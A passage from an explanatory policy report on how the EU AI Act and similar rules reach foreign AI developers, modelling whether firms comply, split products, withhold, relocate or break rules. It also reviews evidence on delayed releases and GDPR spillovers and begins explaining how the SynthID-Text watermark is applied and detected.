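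The EU's requirement for an authorised representative helps only with developers willing to appoint one. The open-source exemption lifts that requirement for many of the developers that would be hardest to find, such as a small group abroad that releases weights for free.

National authorities in the member states do most of the enforcement of the marking duty, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The EU's AI Office handles some cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. A developer with no presence in the EU may therefore face many regulators, none of which has much power over it.

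Intermediaries are easier to deal with, because the rule can bind whoever brings the product into the territory. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider and is responsible for the model, though it may not know how the model was made.

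VPNs, which many people used to get around the age checks in US states, are a different problem because there may be no company between the developer and the user. If a developer blocks European visitors and a few get through anyway, their use is probably "unauthorised" in the Commission's sense, and private users have no duties either. Regulators can still check whether the block is genuine. A developer that bills thousands of French payment cards each month would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen its French users. An EU business that reaches the service through a VPN is still a deployer and has a deployer's duties.

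Models that a developer keeps for its own use abroad are the hardest for the EU to regulate. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the EU market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An American company that relies on an unreleased model to run a service for German customers might therefore have duties under EU law for that model. If the company uses the model only for research in its own laboratory, the EU has almost no power over it, even if the model could cause harm in Europe after escaping or being stolen.

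The EU could ask a developer about its internal models when the developer wants to sell something else in Europe, but it would struggle to check the answers. The government where the laboratory is located can inspect the laboratory itself. A rule tied to the place of development is easier to escape by moving, but it can cover a model that has no users outside the company, which a market-access rule usually can't.

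### One model, three parties

Suppose a Canadian company with no staff or assets in the EU trains a general-purpose language model and uploads the weights to a public repository, where Europeans can download them. The licence is free and open, and training used half the computation above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A start-up in Tallinn builds a public chatbot on the model. A woman in Lisbon downloads the same weights and runs them on her own computer to write stories for her family.

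The Canadian company is the provider of a model it placed on the EU market. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because of the open-source exemption, it doesn't have to provide technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. If it had used more than twice as much computation, it would have to do both, and also notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, but it might have trouble collecting the fines.

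As the provider of an AI system, the start-up must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine and that the chatbot's text carries a machine-readable mark. It can't pass either duty back to the model's provider in Canada, because the transparency article applies to systems and not explicitly to models, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. If the start-up trains the model further on Estonian texts, it becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the start-up's duties as a model provider would cover only the modification.

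The start-up would be in a much worse position if the Canadian licence clearly prohibited use in the EU. It would then be the provider of the whole model. A licence with that restriction is probably not "free and open" in the Commission's sense, so the start-up would probably have to produce technical documentation for a model it had not trained. It would also be breaking the licence.

The woman in Lisbon has no obligations under the Act because her use is personal. If she started using the model for paid work, she would become a deployer and have to label any deepfakes she published, as well as some text on matters of public interest.

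No one is clearly required to watermark her stories. The Canadian company released a model, not a system, and the start-up is responsible only for its own chatbot. If the Canadian company had also released a ready-made writing program, it would have had to mark the program's output, although she could perhaps have removed the code that added the mark. She could write the same unmarked stories with a model from Munich, so this gap is in the EU's own law and would remain even if every other country adopted that law.

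## Predicting how developers respond: the economics of regulatory arbitrage

A developer that sells a chatbot in a country with a new safety rule has five options. It can comply everywhere, split the product, withhold it from that market, move its laboratory or headquarters to another country, or break the rule and hope to get away with it. Developers care about more than profit, but comparing what each option would earn is a good start, and the first three need only five quantities:

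- *R* is the developer's profit in the regulated market, before any cost of complying.
- *W* is its profit everywhere else.
- *F* is the cost of complying in the regulated market, such as running tests or building a watermark.
- *D* is the profit it would lose by applying the safeguard where no law requires it, because some customers dislike the safeguard or because each new market needs extra staff.
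- *S* is the cost of keeping two versions, including the cost of working out which customers should get which.

Many AI companies make losses for years, so "profit" has to include what a developer expects to earn later from customers it wins now.

### Comply, split or withhold

A developer that stays in the regulated market pays *F* whether it releases one version or two, so it splits if *S* is less than *D* and otherwise complies everywhere. Withholding saves *F* plus the smaller of *S* and *D* but costs *R*, so the developer withholds if the total saving is more than *R*.

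The table uses illustrative numbers, with *R* = 100, *W* = 400 and *D* = 15 in every column.

| Option | Profit | *F* = 20, *S* = 10 | *F* = 20, *S* = 25 | *F* = 110, *S* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | *R* + *W* − *F* − *D* | 465 | **465** | 375 |
| Split | *R* + *W* − *F* − *S* | **470** | 455 | 380 |
| Withhold | *W* | 400 | 400 | **400** |

With *F* = 20 and *S* = 10, the developer splits and earns 470. If a second version costs 25 instead of 10, the developer earns more by complying everywhere, and customers abroad get a safeguard that their own governments don't require. If compliance costs 110, more than the regulated market is worth, the developer withholds.

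A stricter rule can therefore protect fewer people. Suppose the developer is complying everywhere, with *S* at 25 and *D* at 15. Legislators then tighten the rule, which makes the safeguard more annoying to customers and raises *D* to 30. Because *D* now exceeds *S*, the developer will split, and customers abroad will lose the protection they had.

A large foreign business has the same effect. *W* doesn't appear in either condition, but *D* usually grows with *W*, because a safeguard that puts off one customer in fifty costs more when there are more customers. *S* grows much less, since a second version of a piece of software costs about the same to maintain however many people use it. If the developer's foreign profits doubled to 800, *D* would probably double to 30, and the developer would split. A small country's rule is therefore less likely to spread than a large country's, even if no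 developer leaves.

### When moving pays

Under a market-access rule, moving the headquarters changes none of the five quantities, so with *S* at 10 the developer still earns at most 470 before paying for the move. If the move costs 30, it keeps at most 440.

Moving can be profitable if the rule applies to whoever develops models in the territory. If such a rule covers everything the developer makes, including what it sells abroad, splitting is impossible and a developer that stays earns 465. A developer that leaves keeps all its customers and avoids *F* and *D*, so it earns 500 minus the cost of moving. It therefore gains by leaving if the move costs less than 35. A real developer would pay to move once but avoid many years of compliance costs, which makes moving more attractive than in this example, though it might also lose researchers who don't want to go.

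Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of the Brussels effect, makes a similar distinction between rules on consumer markets and rules on capital in *Exporting Standards* (2014). Consumers are unlikely to leave Europe over a product standard. But a company can incorporate elsewhere to avoid a high corporate tax, and traders can take their business to another financial centre to avoid a tax on transactions.

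A developer that plans to break a market-access rule may still benefit from moving out of the territory, because fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets there.

### Breaking the rule

With *F* at 20 and *S* at 10, the cheapest way to comply costs 30. Suppose the developer ignores the rule instead. The fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover of 2,000, or 60. The regulator has a 30% chance of catching it, so the expected fine is 18. On average the developer earns 482 by breaking the rule, 12 more than by splitting.

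The 3% figure is realistic because it is the maximum fine large companies face for breaking the EU's marking duty. Providers of general-purpose models face the same maximum, according to Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI*. Even if the regulator always imposed the full fine, it would have to catch more than half of offenders to make compliance cheaper.

Getting caught can cost a developer more than the fine, however. If the news also drives away customers worth 50, the expected cost of breaking the rule rises to 33, slightly more than the cost of complying. A regulator that has caught a developer once will also probably check again, and if a second fine is almost certain, continuing to break the rule would cost about 60 a year. The developer would then do better to comply, though it may still have gained by waiting until the first fine.

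Losing access to the market is a bigger threat. If the regulator also bars the developer, which then loses its profit of 100 in that market, the expected cost of breaking the rule is 48. Compliance is then cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 19%, rather than 50%. Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can force foreign companies to adjust only if it can impose such costs by excluding firms that don't comply.

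The chance of getting caught depends partly on what the regulator decides to do. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government passes a rule, companies comply, evade it or withdraw, and the government then either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. A company that expects the government to tolerate evasion has little reason to comply.

The EU's enforcement of its data protection law, the GDPR, has been mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, report an estimated 91 fines in the law's first year and 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But they also cite a finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved in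 2021. For the AI Act, the European Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff. The Act's enforcement framework became active on August 2, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, so there is little enforcement record yet.

Heavy fines can also backfire when a rule is vague. A developer may pay *F* and still be fined because the regulator disagrees about what counts as compliance. Since the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can exceed everything the developer earns in the regulated market, so withholding the product there may be the safest choice. Meta and Apple gave legal uncertainty as their reason for delaying AI products in Europe, according to Lancieri and colleagues.

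### Bradford's five conditions

A de facto Brussels effect occurs when firms comply with an EU rule everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for it, and each has a rough equivalent in the model.

| Bradford's condition | What it means | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | The market has many well-off customers, and sellers can't easily replace them elsewhere | *R* is more than *F* plus the smaller of *S* and *D* |
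| Regulatory capacity | Officials have the expertise to write rules and the power to punish breaches | Breaking the rule costs more than complying |
| Preference for strict rules | No other important market already requires as much | *F* is more than zero |
| Inelastic targets | The rule applies to something that can't easily move, such as a consumer market | Moving does not remove *F* |
| Non-divisibility | Firms can't keep different standards in different markets, or can't do so cheaply | *S* is at least as large as *D* |

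If only the first four conditions hold, foreign firms follow the EU standard in the EU but not necessarily elsewhere. They apply it worldwide only if the fifth also holds.

Market power varies by industry. EU rules on recycling old cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none there. EU rules would likewise have little effect on an AI developer with few European customers.

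Bradford describes three reasons why a firm might be unable to divide its business. The first is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet EU chemical rules, whether or not it sold them in Europe, and Bradford attributes choices like this to the savings from a single production process. The second is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it. The third is technical. Google, for example, had difficulty separating the data it collected in Europe from the rest.

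Technical obstacles to dividing a product may not last. Bradford points out that these obstacles give companies a reason to invent ways of dividing their products, which in the model means reducing *S*. Companies that apply an AI safeguard worldwide in its first year could later limit it to the regulated market, once engineers find a reliable way to identify the users there.

### The forecast for the AI Act

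Siegmann and Anderljung extended Bradford's theory and applied it to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, enough to give large companies a strong reason to stay. Whether those companies would also follow the EU's rules elsewhere depended on costs much like *S* and *D*, and Siegmann and Anderljung looked closely at what makes these costs large or small.

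*S* depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If a rule requires different training data, the developer may have to train a second model, which is expensive. If it requires just a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, the developer can show the notice only to European visitors. Tesla once limited its Autopilot driving software in Europe through an update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

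*D* is small when most of the compliance cost is a one-off. A company that has designed a process for managing risks can apply it worldwide for little more, but if a rule requires people to oversee the system, the company may need more staff as the number of users grows. *D* may also be small in a market with only a few large firms, since all of them may adopt the same standard and then none loses customers to the others. *D* can even be negative if customers abroad take EU compliance as a sign of quality, in which case the developer would comply everywhere even if splitting were free.

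On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rules for AI in medical devices to spread. Manufacturers tend to make one device for the whole world, and a second version could mean repeating expensive safety studies. They thought rules might also spread for some general-purpose models and for software that helps companies hire and manage workers. Rules on credit scoring and most government uses would probably stay in Europe because those markets are already regional, and most of the bans would probably stay there too because a company can withhold the banned product only in Europe. They expected duties to disclose chatbots and AI-generated content to have a weak effect abroad, unless customers came to trust companies more for disclosing.

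The forecast also differed by type of requirement. Rules on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity seemed fairly likely to improve products everywhere. The effect of rules on training data was harder to predict. Such rules apply early in development, which makes a second version expensive, but if regulators insisted on European data, companies would have to build separate models anyway.

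The forecast is least certain for general-purpose models, the main subject of pre-release testing. The 2021 proposal contained no duties specific to them, and the EU's institutions were still debating whether to add some. Siegmann and Anderljung could say only that the outcome would depend on the final text and on whether compliance required changes to training.

### Reasons to expect less

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, expects a more limited effect. Making a different version of a physical product can require a second production line, but code is much easier to vary, so *S* is often low. A company that builds a separate hiring system for each client can pay for human oversight of the European systems and skip it for the others. LinkedIn would find this much harder, because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users.

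Brookings agrees with Siegmann and Anderljung about most of the Act, including medical devices and international platforms, but not about chatbot notices. Brookings expected websites to show the notices worldwide because adding one is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that showing it only to Europeans is trivial too. Both are trivial, so *S* and *D* are both close to zero and the model can't predict which is smaller. Reputation or an engineer's convenience could decide where a company shows the notice. For harder technical changes, *S* may differ between companies, as it seems to have done in 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about text marking.

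Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that the Act is always the strictest rule. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other jurisdictions could go further, and a product that satisfied the Act might still be illegal elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung had assumed, for simplicity, that an EU-compliant product would be legal everywhere. Where two countries' rules conflict outright, a law-abiding developer has to make separate versions of its product or withhold it from one of the countries, whatever the values of *S* and *D*.

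Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI differs from the earlier digital cases in three ways: its risks are much less certain than those of, for example, data collection; companies need regulation to make their products trusted; and a few giants may not dominate the market as they do on the rest of the internet. A less concentrated market would weaken the Brussels effect, because small regional developers have no foreign business to which they could extend an EU standard. But the need for trust could just as easily strengthen it, because if customers everywhere want regulated AI, *D* is low or negative and developers have a reason to comply worldwide.

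Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy, and may insist on their own rules even when this is expensive. The model takes costs as given, but a government can change them. For example, if it requires companies to train on local data, they have to build a separate version for that country whatever the EU does.

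### Compliance costs and the size of the developer

Two estimates of the AI Act's cost date from the 2021 proposal. The European Commission's impact assessment put the cost at 6–10% of the investment in a high-risk system, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. The Commission called this a theoretical maximum because the estimate assumed that developers did not already meet any of the requirements. A study that the Commission ordered from outside researchers estimated about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory information service.

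Percentages like these are misleading for very large or very small companies, because much of the cost doesn't depend on size. The outside study also estimated the cost of a new quality management system, the set of documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and checks its products. Setting one up would cost €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. With the setup cost spread over five years, the total is about €110,000–137,000 a year. That is 11–14% of sales for a company with annual sales of €1 million, but little more than 0.01% for one with sales of €1 billion.

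A company that already has such a system would pay much less. The estimates also don't apply well to the most advanced general-purpose models, which are subject to different duties and cost far more to build than an average AI product. No one can yet check the estimates against real bills because the Act's main duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

Fragmentation multiplies the fixed cost of compliance. Fritz and Giardini, who run Digital Policy Alert, compared 11 AI rulebooks and sorted their contents into 70 kinds of requirement. They found that governments with the same aims often wrote different rules, and that even the same requirement varied in its details. For instance, a developer whose system causes an accident may have to notify several authorities, each with its own deadline and list of what to report.

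Small developers suffer most from this, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large developer earns 50 in each of ten equal markets and a small one earns 2 in each. Each market has its own rule, which costs any developer 3 to meet. The small developer would lose money in every market, so it closes. If the large one takes over its customers, it earns 52 and pays 3 in each market, which leaves it with 490 in total. The governments could instead agree on one common rule, which developers would pay for only once.

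| Rules | Large developer's profit | Small developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different rules, each costing 3 | 490 | 0 (closes) |
| One common rule costing 12 | 488 | 8 |
| One common rule costing 25 | 495 | 0 (closes) |

The small developer survives only under the cheaper common rule, even though that rule costs four times as much as any single national rule. The large developer earns most under the expensive common rule, which saves it from meeting ten different rules and also removes a competitor. If it gained no customers from the small developer's closure, it would prefer the cheaper common rule. A large company that campaigns for strict international standards may sincerely want safer AI, but it could also want the customers of smaller competitors that would close.

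According to Bradford, exporters that have already paid to meet an EU standard often lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors who sell only at home have to pay as well. Siegmann and Anderljung add that higher barriers to entry could make large companies' profits in the EU more secure. They expect those companies, which already have compliance departments, to keep investing there while smaller ones hold back.

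There is less evidence that small developers leave. Siegmann and Anderljung call the evidence from the GDPR weak and inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups did not settle whether the law had helped or harmed innovation, though other researchers concluded that it favoured large companies. Fritz and Giardini say that divergent rules hurt small firms most, but the companies they name as having withheld products or left a market are Meta, OpenAI and Apple. Small firms may be leaving without making the news, or may never have planned to sell abroad.

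Legislators can reduce the burden with thresholds, such as California's minimum number of users or the EU's computation threshold for systemic risk. These thresholds help keep small developers in the market, but they also leave more systems outside the safeguard, and harmful activity can move to those systems.

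## What developers have done when rules differed

When Apple released Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, in September 2026, European Mac owners got it but European iPhone owners did not. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. Those duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac's. The AI Act doesn't explain the difference, because it treats phones and computers alike. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple had divided an earlier AI launch in the same way for the same reason.

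In most of the well-known cases of AI products missing from Europe, as in this one, the company blames an EU law that concerns competition or privacy rather than AI safety.

### Products that arrived late or not at all

The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products use the same iPhone functions as its own. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), that would mean giving any rival assistant access to private data and control over other apps without adequate protection. Apple proposed launching Siri AI at once and introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary program that would make the access safer, but the Commission refused.

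The European Commission gives a different account in its *EU Citizens Q&A*. It argues that nothing in the DMA prohibits the launch and that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply, beyond asking for an exemption of 18 months or more. In both accounts, Apple wanted to launch first and open the iPhone to rivals later. The dispute is over whether that was a plan to comply or a request for an exemption.

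Apple has an interest in blaming the law. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), published on September 24, listed features that its European customers were missing. On the same day, Apple (2025) asked the Commission to repeal the DMA. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suspects that Apple is holding back Siri AI partly so that annoyed customers will pressure the Commission. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) notes that this is Gurman's opinion and that Apple has not confirmed it. In early October, Gurman thought European iPhone owners would have to wait at least about five more months.

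Apple's earlier delays were mostly shorter than the headlines suggested. In June 2024 it said that "regulatory uncertainties" would keep Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI features, out of the EU that year, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). The features came out elsewhere on October 28, 2024, and, according to 9to5Mac, reached European iPhones on March 31, 2025. Most Europeans lost less than that five-month gap suggests, because the features at first worked only in US English, as PPC Land notes, and Apple added more languages in the same update that brought them to the EU.

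In a second delay, Apple's Live Translation feature, which translates conversations through AirPods earphones, reached the EU about three months late. Apple's *Live Translation on AirPods expands to the EU* (2025) attributes the wait to extra engineering needed to comply with the DMA.

In 2024 Meta postponed its Meta AI assistant in the EU after the Irish data protection authority asked it to change how it trained its models, according to Thurrott's *Apple Intelligence to Launch in the EU in Spring 2025*. It released a text-only version there in March 2025. Meta also decided not to release its new models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the models directly, although they may use products that others build with them. Because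 the models are open-weight, someone in the EU who ignores the licence can still run a copy.

| What customers missed | Law blamed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy | About four weeks in April 2023 |
| Threads, Meta's rival to X, in the EU | DMA | About five months in 2023 |
| Meta AI in the EU | Privacy | About nine months, from June 2024 |
| Meta's image-and-text Llama models in the EU | Privacy and general uncertainty | Still excluded in the April 2025 licence |
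| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | DMA | Five months, from October 2024 |
| iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, in the EU | DMA | Still missing after a year, in September 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods in the EU | DMA | About three months, from September 2025 |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones | DMA | Began in September 2026, with no end date by early October |

Half of these cases come from Apple, which has been fighting the DMA for years. The Apple cases are good evidence that a very large company will hold a product back from a market as big as the EU, at least for a few months. But they are a poor guide to how companies would respond to rules on watermarks or safety tests, because having to open a phone to competitors threatens a company's business in a way that having to mark text does not.

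The closest thing to a withdrawal over a safeguard comes from advertising. In 2025, Meta and Google restricted political advertisements in the EU in response to a law on transparency and targeting (Markeviciute 2026, *The EU's Digital Markets Act*). Voters may be at least as well protected as the legislators intended, since an advertisement that never runs can't mislead anyone. But the legislators had chosen to regulate political advertising, not ban it, and campaigns lost a way of reaching voters.

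Fritz and Giardini report that Apple also removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store because of new rules there. Most of those apps' developers had no say in the decision, since Apple controls the store. In the same article, written before March 2025, they state that Apple will not bring its AI to Europe. Lists of withheld products go out of date quickly, and readers who rely on an old one will overestimate how much companies withhold.

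### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) treats this as typical of technology companies, which threaten to leave the EU or hold back new services. Until recently, many of them backed down.

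According to the article, a manufacturer that leaves Europe can ship the same goods to another country, but a digital company loses its European revenue because it can already serve as many customers elsewhere as it likes. Europe accounted for 24% of Apple's revenue and 22% of Meta's, based on their annual reports at the time.

The evidence on whether developers move their laboratories, as distinct from leaving a market, is mostly what they say they might do. For its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, asked 113 start-ups about the proposed law and found that 16% were considering either giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. That figure combines two very different decisions, and the start-ups answered while legislators were still negotiating the text.

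Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and on exports of advanced chips to China, not to any safety rule. Those limits depend on where a company is based, so moving could help Manus avoid them.

Moving doesn't free a company from a market-access rule such as the AI Act, so the lack of documented moves is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how burdensome the rule is. A count of moves would also miss a founder who chose San Francisco over Berlin at the start, or a company that kept its European office but hired all its new staff in London. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until late 2027, so the companies with most reason to leave may not have decided yet. Responses can also be slow once a rule applies. French manufacturers' imports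 took eight years to show a clear response to the EU's carbon price.

### One version or two

Developers that stay in the European market can still limit a change to Europe. The Competition Policy International article gives three older examples of companies doing this. Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, Google changed how it listed shopping-comparison sites, and Meta offered paid subscriptions in place of targeted advertising.

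Apple, by contrast, gave up its own charging socket on iPhones everywhere after the EU required a common one. The article cites reputation as a reason, besides the cost of making two kinds of phone. A company looks bad if it gives something useful only to Europeans, but it also risks looking bad if it extends a change that is a nuisance to everyone else.

In an analysis published in July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for signs of wider compliance in what 2,973 companies disclose about their use of AI. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

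Only 13% of the companies, or about 386, have any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% (about 205) cite the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it (about 96) are based outside the EU. That is roughly 3% of the companies in the dataset. About 34 of the 96 are American.

Hajdari first writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later acknowledges that it can bind foreign companies too. Many of the American companies in the group have large European businesses, so they may well be describing a legal duty rather than a foreign standard they chose to adopt.

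Citing a law is also much easier than changing a product. A company might mention the Act because it applies the rules to all its customers, because it applies them only to Europeans, or because its lawyers are monitoring them. A count of citations doesn't show which reason applies. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the data come from public disclosures and survey responses, so companies are largely describing themselves. In a report based on the same data project, 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessment, according to Thomson Reuters. Only 12.4% have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions.

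*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, concedes, though sympathetic, that whether companies mention the Act is not the real test. Better evidence would come from comparing what the same product does for customers in Ohio and Lyon before and after a rule takes effect. Nobody has done this for the AI Act on any scale, but researchers have done something similar for the EU's privacy law.

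### Effects that researchers have measured

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) studied how web pages contact other companies, such as advertising networks and services that count visitors, when someone opens them. They tracked these contacts on more than 110,000 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 until six months afterwards. The websites cut these contacts substantially, including websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. This is direct evidence of a Brussels effect, because visitors outside the EU were also getting pages that shared less of their data.

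The changes companies make when a rule takes effect may not last. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites as EU users saw them. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the sites' use of outside technology companies fell by 15%. By the end of that year the overall drop had disappeared, although an effect remained in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Website owners seem to have been cautious until they saw how strictly regulators would enforce the law, and then relaxed. Developers could do the same with an AI safeguard, so their behaviour in its first few months is a weak guide to what they will do later.

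The GDPR also drove some products away. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. This effect is much larger than any in the record on AI, and it fell on a market full of small developers. It is also harder to attribute to the law with confidence, because the GDPR took effect everywhere at once. The estimate therefore relies heavily on timing, and any other change in the store around that time could distort it.

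Some publishers responded to the GDPR by blocking European readers. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in 2018 that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in the EU two months after the law took effect. A local newspaper in Illinois loses very little by blocking readers in Belgium, because it earns almost nothing from them. Apple can't do the same, because a quarter of its revenue comes from Europe.

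The best-studied withdrawal of an AI service is that of ChatGPT from Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until April 28. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used the block as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They also compared Italy's Google searches and traffic through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, with a benchmark built from other countries' data, and found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

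It is unclear whether Italian programmers' output fell because they lost ChatGPT and recovered because they found a way round the block. A 50% drop is surprisingly large for the loss of a tool that was four months old, and the same two researchers later got a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people looked for ways round the block is separate from the productivity figures and easier to believe, particularly as Americans did the same when age checks cut off access to Pornhub, but it doesn't show what share of Italian users succeeded.

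None of these studies gives a leakage rate, but a study of banks in Britain does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators set each bank its own minimum level of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The requirement covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which their home regulators supervised. Branches and subsidiaries could compete for the same borrowers. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared the two groups. When a bank's requirement rose, it lent less. Competing branches then lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

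That third is close to the 27% that economic models predict on average for carbon leakage, though the mechanism is different. Borrowers switched to a lender that was already there and that the rule did not cover, so no bank had to move. An AI safeguard could leak in the same way if users switched to a developer that ignores the rule, and a company watching its competitors would notice this long before anyone relocated a laboratory. The rate for bank lending can't be applied to AI, because a borrower has to persuade a new lender to take on the loan, whereas anyone can usually start using a new chatbot.

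### Which responses are common, and what the record misses

The most visible response, at least among very large companies, is to delay a release, usually by less than a year. Developers also commonly make separate European versions. Some comply worldwide, though this is harder to document, and few seem to have moved because of an AI safety rule. The evidence for each of these responses is biased in a different way.

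| Response | How often it turns up | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a product | Often, among a few very large companies | The company chooses which law to blame, and the start of a delay gets more attention than its end |
| Withholding it for good | Less often for AI, more often where the market is worth little to the seller | A small developer that never enters a market makes no announcement |
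| Splitting | Often, in competition and privacy cases | Outsiders notice only if they compare the versions |
| Complying everywhere | Sometimes | Companies describe themselves favourably, and short studies catch early caution |
| Moving | Rarely, despite many threats | A threat costs nothing, and a company that starts out elsewhere never has to move |
| Breaking the rule | Unknown | Offenders hide it, so it appears only when someone catches them |

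The best-documented decisions are those of companies like Apple and Meta, which announce them and are followed by journalists. Small developers are the least documented, although the app-store study suggests that they may be the most likely to disappear. A legislator who hears only from large companies will probably worry too much about delayed products and too little about developers that close without publicity or never enter the market.

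## What a watermark tells when only some AI systems carry one

Developers that ignore a marking rule, or that no rule covers, put unmarked AI text into circulation. This makes a missing watermark much weaker evidence that a person wrote a text, but it hardly weakens a detected watermark as evidence that an AI system did.

### How a text watermark works

At each step, a language model gives every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The watermark changes only how software then picks the next token.

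Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind developed and Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. The same key and tokens always give the same seed, but the seed looks random to anyone without the key.

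The software uses the seed to give each possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. It repeats this to get several independent sets of scores, then holds a knockout tournament. With three sets of scores, it draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. It pairs them at random, and the token with the higher first score wins each pair, with ties settled by chance. The four winners compete on their second scores, the last two compete on their third, and the winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

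A very unlikely token rarely enters the tournament, so the watermark doesn't add odd words to the text. The scores favour "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others, so each word's average chance of being chosen stays the same. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, about 20 million in total, and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

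A detector needs the key, but not the model, to check a passage. It works out the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the token that appears there, and averages all the scores. The average is about one half for text written without the key and higher for watermarked text, because tokens with higher scores were more likely to be chosen.

Each company has its own watermarking key, and perhaps its own method, so Anthropic's detector can estimate only whether Claude was involved. It cannot distinguish text with another company's watermark from unmarked text.

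### Why short and factual texts give weak evidence

A simplified version with one round, and so one score per token, shows how much text a detector needs. If *S* of the *N* tokens in a passage score 1, the detector can calculate

*z* = (*S* − *N*/2) / (√*N*/2)

The *z*-score is how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. Only about 1% of human-written passages have a *z* above 2.33.

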